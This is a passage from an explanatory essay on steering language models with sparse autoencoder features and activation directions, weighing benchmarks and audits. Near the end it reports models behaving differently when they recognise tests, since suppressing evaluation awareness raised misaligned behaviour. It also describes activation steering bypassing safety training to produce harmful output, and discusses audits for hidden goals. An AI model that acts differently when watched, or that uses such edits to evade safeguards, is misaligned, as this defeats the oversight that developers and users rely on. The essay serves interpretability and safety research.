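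*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the same inference for truthfulness, which earlier work had traced to particular attention heads. A simple edit gave very different results at those heads than at randomly chosen ones. When the edit was optimized for each set of heads, it worked about as well at the supposed location as training the whole model for the same purpose. But optimized edits at 16 random heads were often just as effective, so the success at the supposed location was no evidence that truthfulness was located there.

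### Controls for the stronger claim

To show that a coffee feature helps a model recommend espresso, a researcher should start with conversations in which the feature is already active. Using the clean edit, the researcher lowers the feature to a value it has in other ordinary conversations and checks whether the model recommends espresso less often. This tests what the feature contributes at its natural strength. A null edit should change nothing. Edits of the same length along random directions, or along similar features such as one for tea, should have less effect on espresso recommendations.

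To test the feature's role, the researcher has to predict what happens between the edit and the answer. The researcher might predict that lowering the coffee feature will weaken a later "say espresso" feature but won't affect features for the language of the reply. The researcher can then lower the coffee feature again while holding "say espresso" at its original value. If the proposed path is right, most of the effect should disappear. If the recommendations still become rarer, the effect reaches the output by another path. Repeating the experiment with later neurons held within their normal ranges would help detect a path that exists only because of the edit.

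If lowering the feature has no effect, another part of the model may have compensated for it. The researcher can look for parts that become more active after the edit and suppress them along with the feature. If espresso disappears only when both are low, the two parts can substitute for each other.

A developer who only wants the model to stop recommending espresso can skip many of these experiments. Liu and Chen note that an edit that works through an unusual mechanism may be acceptable if the only claim is that it controls the model's behaviour.

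## Whether steering gives control

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to stop recommending medicines and turns down a feature labelled "medicines". This counts as control only if the assistant stops recommending them. Turning the feature down halfway should reduce the number of recommendations, not cause some unrelated change. The edit should work for every kind of question and leave the assistant's other abilities intact. It should also work better than a simpler method, such as telling the assistant not to recommend medicines. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that changing one feature could have the intended effect, but it did not test the other requirements.

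### The intended effect

Durmus and colleagues ran a larger test, published as Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias or political ideology, one at a time, and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Several features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Raising a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered that share by 47 points.

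Turning up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" over the same range raised the model's gender bias score by 10 percent, the opposite of what a developer might hope for. The feature is active on discussions of gender bias, and Durmus and colleagues suggest that amplifying it may have made the model put too much weight on gender. A developer cannot tell from a label that names a topic which way the feature will shift the model's answers.

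Ronge and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model for an example of a bird and strengthened a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics". The answer changed from a hummingbird to an American robin, and stayed a robin at strengths of 2, 5 and 10.

Steering some features has little effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes tests at steering strengths of up to 20 on a model with 9 billion weights. In layer 20, 2.7 percent of the features failed to reach the required effect at any strength, compared with 46 percent in layer 36. The tests excluded features with almost no influence on the output, so the failure rate for a whole dictionary would probably be higher.

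### The intended amount

Ronge's team prompted Llama with "My favorite sport is", and it continued with "baseball". They then amplified the only tennis feature in layer 16. At a strength of 1, the model wrote about soccer and basketball but not tennis. At a strength of 2, it named tennis and praised Serena Williams and Roger Federer.

Ronge and colleagues could not explain the detour through soccer, but simple arithmetic can produce one. Suppose that each unit of steering adds 3 to the model's next-word score for tennis, 1 to the score for soccer, which is a related sport, and nothing to the score for baseball:

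| Steering strength | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | Baseball |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | Soccer |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | Tennis |

These invented numbers show how a correctly labelled tennis feature could lead to soccer at low strength, because soccer started with a much higher score. The result could also be due to chance, since the team sampled its text with some randomness and shows only one continuation for each strength. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at many strengths would show whether it rises steadily. Even if it does, a developer who sees only the model's text can still get the wrong sport after a small change in strength.

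Steering too strongly can also make the output worse. A feature for the effects of coffee on health changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee at a strength of 5. At 6 and 8 the model first named a cup of hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. The useful strength also differs between features, so a developer has to tune each feature separately. The general coffee feature worked at 2, while the features for regret and for hypothetical statements required 10 and 15.

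### Across contexts and layers

Some of the Ronge team's features steered the model even when the prompt made the intended effect unlikely. The regret feature made the model write a sad story after "The best thing that ever happened to me was". The feature for hypothetical statements made it fill an explanation of photosynthesis with "would" and "would have".

Other features also affected text that their labels did not cover. Turning down the feature labelled as exposure to hazards made a text about laboratory work mention protection less, but it also removed the word "exposure" from a text about camera settings. Turning down the supposed coffee feature that was active on the letters "coff" changed "coffin" to "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. A developer who relied on the labels would not have expected the camera and funeral edits, although they were consistent with what activated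 the features.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Ronge and colleagues found that steering in early layers tended to make the model's behaviour chaotic, steering in late layers often had little effect, and steering in the middle layers gave the best compromise. They did not measure this systematically, but the high failure rate in layer 36 of the 9-billion-weight model fits the pattern.

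Most of this evidence comes from short texts. Ronge's team generated 70 tokens at a time, about the length of a paragraph. An edit that works for one paragraph might fail or build up small errors over a long conversation.

### Without damage elsewhere

Durmus and colleagues used two knowledge tests to check whether steering harmed Claude's performance, one covering many school and university subjects and the other covering medical research. They tried steering strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, scores held up fairly well between −5 and 5, which they called the "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside that range.

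Ronge and colleagues point out that a model can keep its abilities because the steering did very little. A model steered with a feature that has no effect would pass a general-knowledge test at every strength, so retained ability is informative only when researchers also measure the intended effect. The objection applies to a feature for immigration, which changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points, but not to the anti-abortion feature, which had a large effect within the range.

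A model can also keep its general knowledge while its behaviour changes in unintended ways. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, far more than the immigration feature did, although the anti-abortion feature did not seem to be active on text about immigration. The "gender bias awareness" feature raised the model's age bias score by 13 percent, which a developer who tested only for gender bias would have missed. Anthropic applied the steering to both the user's question and Claude's answer, so part of these effects may come from a change in how the model processed the question.

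More encouragingly, the same study found that raising a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent, without making the model less accurate on that test. Steering with a neutrality feature also reduced bias in all nine categories, with a slight loss of accuracy. Both results come from multiple-choice questions with only 10 sampled answers each, and the study tested 29 features from a dictionary of millions.

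The behaviour that safety training targets is harder to isolate. According to *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering a model towards refusal also made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of facts and reasoning. Steering gives developers little control if users lose useful answers along with dangerous ones.

### Better than simpler means

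Anthropic's researchers also tried changing Claude's political answers by rewording the prompt. In these limited experiments, prompting was about as effective as feature steering and about as prone to side effects. Side effects are therefore not unique to feature steering, but a method that needs a dictionary of millions of features ought to work better than a sentence of instructions.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They used 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma-2 models. The steered model received an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, and had to bring a given concept into its reply. Another language model then gave the reply 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency (f), for following the instruction (i) and for including the concept (c). The overall score is

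3 / (1/f + 1/i + 1/c)

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent poem that ignores the concept gets nothing, and neither does a page of repeated words about the concept. The score therefore combines the intended effect with some of the possible damage, which a test of retained ability alone cannot do. These are the averages for the larger model, out of 2:

| Method | Steering in layer 20 | Steering in layer 31 |
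|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Training an edit to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Training small additions to the weights (LoRA) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Training a single direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE feature | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Prompting won easily, and SAE features came last. Even the simple subtraction of two averages beat them, though it needs examples of the concept.

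This ranking partly depends on how researchers choose a feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that track the input from features that drive the output. One Gemma feature was active on the word "primary". Turning it up did nothing useful, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up a feature for hair, by contrast, led the model to describe a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At too high a strength, the model just repeated "hair".

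To find features like the one for hair, Arad and colleagues take the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. They amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and calculate an output score from how much more likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. Few features both track the input and drive the output well. On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave average scores of 0.55 in layer 20 and 0.47 in layer 31. These are about three times the original SAE scores and close to those achieved by training small additions to the weights.

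However, Arad and colleagues scored 0.29 and 0.39 without the filter, so other differences in their procedure account for much of the gain, and for most of it in layer 31. The filtered averages also exclude the features that failed the filter, so they don't help a developer who needs to control a concept whose feature scores badly. And the output score depends on particular words, so it works better for a concept like hair than for honesty, which has no short list of words.

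Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They compared the activity of Gemma features with users' tags on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best-matching features for each forum. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used the same one for all. In several forums the features then did about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Adding a filter based on Arad's output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that a feature with an accurate label is often good for steering.

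Their method starts from the features and keeps those that match a common tag, whereas a developer usually starts from a concept and needs a feature for it, which may not exist. Prompting also scored better with the new labels, probably because a simple tag is easier to follow than a long automated description. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it less useful in products than in research.

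Steering with one feature may not be enough when a dictionary has split a concept across several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour do not give the best steering. Features whose directions are similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours could improve steering.

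Directions computed directly from activations can steer a model much better than SAE features can. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether methods can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in each of 32 languages while keeping the answer relevant. One method subtracts the model's average activation on other languages from its average on the target language, then adds the difference to the model's activations as it runs. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this method scored 84.5, while the same subtraction on an SAE's features scored 42.3.

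The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 can't be attributed to the dictionary alone. Plain activations worked best in layer 20 and SAE features in layer 25, but the SAE method could use only layers for which someone had already trained an SAE. Both settings had a nominal strength of 5, which may not have changed the activations equally. Testing both methods in the same layer, with edits of the same length, would be fairer. Whatever the cause of the gap, a developer who wants to control a model's language has good reason for now to choose plain activations over SAE features.

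Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, likewise steer without a dictionary. For each layer, they train a predictor to tell whether a prompt involves a chosen concept, using as few as 64 labelled prompts. They then compute

M = average of g·gᵀ

where g lists how much the prediction changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. The main direction of M is the one along which the predictor is most sensitive. The researchers add a multiple of this direction to the activations in every layer:

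h′ = h + ε·c

Here c is the direction for that layer and ε is the strength, chosen for each concept and model. Adding directions together also combined concepts, for example to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

A later version of this work, published in *Science* in February 2026, covered 512 concepts and found that larger models were easier to steer. This is good evidence that directions can control many kinds of output, and it makes it less likely that steering works only in small models. It is not evidence for SAE features in particular, because the directions came from labelled examples rather than from an SAE.

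Easier steering also helps people who want to misuse a model. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama towards harmfulness, it wrote Social Security numbers that online checking services accepted as valid. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can bypass its safety training, so making an open-weight model easier to steer gives its developer less control over how others use it.

### Steering as a test instrument

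Prompting does well on AxBench because developers train models to follow instructions, and an instruction such as "mention baseball" is easy to follow. But an auditor cannot use a prompt to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested, whereas steering can directly weaken the model's representation of the test. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent.

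Steering does not have to work as well in an audit as in a product. Nobody has to use the steered model afterwards, so some damage is acceptable, and an edit that works only sometimes can still expose a problem. But the auditor has to rule out that the edit caused the problem. Suppressing a direction for evaluation awareness might also make the model less cautious, just as steering the gender feature affected age bias. The model might then misbehave for that reason, even though it still recognised the test.

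Steering the model by the same amount along random directions is a useful control. If the rate stays near 0 percent, general damage is a poor explanation for the 8 percent. Steering along directions for caution or ethical concern would be a stricter control. Even if the result held up against both, the 8 percent would not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It could be too low if the model still recognised some of the tests, or too high if the edit also removed some caution.

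Steering can also check what another tool has found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, which ended in "grab it". The text from their natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in that text, along with related words such as "carrot", and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference, Δ, to the model's activation at the end of the first line:

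h′ = h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

Rescaling Δ to the length of h means α alone sets the size of the edit relative to the activation. When α was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

This success rate would be far too low for a product that controls poems, but it can be good enough for an audit. It is quite a strong check on the tool, because a model with no plan at that point would have little reason to start writing about mice.

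### Changing behaviour and assuring safety

Turning down a harmful feature shows that a model's behaviour can change, but it does not show that the model is safe, because other harmful goals or processes may have been missed. For the same reason, an audit can establish that a model misbehaves, but finding no misbehaviour does not establish that the model is safe.

A partial dictionary cannot support that claim. Suppose a model has four ways of deceiving people, and a dictionary has features for three of them. Turning down all three could make deception much rarer in tests and give the developer more confidence. The remaining deception would all come from the fourth, and searching the same dictionary again would not find it. Researchers found the gaps in Anthropic's largest dictionary by checking it against a list of London's boroughs, but nobody has a similar list of harmful concepts. Ronge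 and colleagues add that Anthropic has not precisely defined a complete set of features.

Larger dictionaries would help but would not settle the matter, because absorption would remain and some harmful behaviour may have no feature at all.

The best reply is that no safeguard offers complete assurance, and partial evidence still has value. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a dangerous hidden goal. A search of their features detects the goal in 60 of the 100 and never raises a false alarm. Of the 940 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so the risk has fallen from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent. In general, if p is the risk beforehand and d is the share of dangerous models that the search detects, the risk after a clean result is

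p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The risk reaches zero only if d is 1, meaning that the search catches every dangerous model. Testing the models' behaviour as well can reduce the risk further. If those tests catch half of the remaining 40 dangerous models, 20 of the 920 models that pass both checks are dangerous, or about 2.2 percent.

The benefit depends on the safeguards failing in different cases. If the behavioural tests catch only models that the feature search has already caught, the risk stays at 4.3 percent. But a feature search may catch a model that passes every behavioural test because it recognises them, and a harmful process that the search misses because no feature represents it may still show up in behaviour. This is a reason to combine feature analysis with methods that do not look inside the model, such as limits on what the model is allowed to do.

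Developers don't know d, the probability that an audit finds a problem if there is one. They can estimate it by planting problems in models and counting how many an audit finds, but real problems may be harder to detect than planted ones. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a planted motive, access to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gave no reliable improvement, so d may sometimes be close to zero for a search of SAE features. A clean result would then hardly change the estimated risk, and a developer who found it reassuring might relax other safeguards that reduce the risk more.
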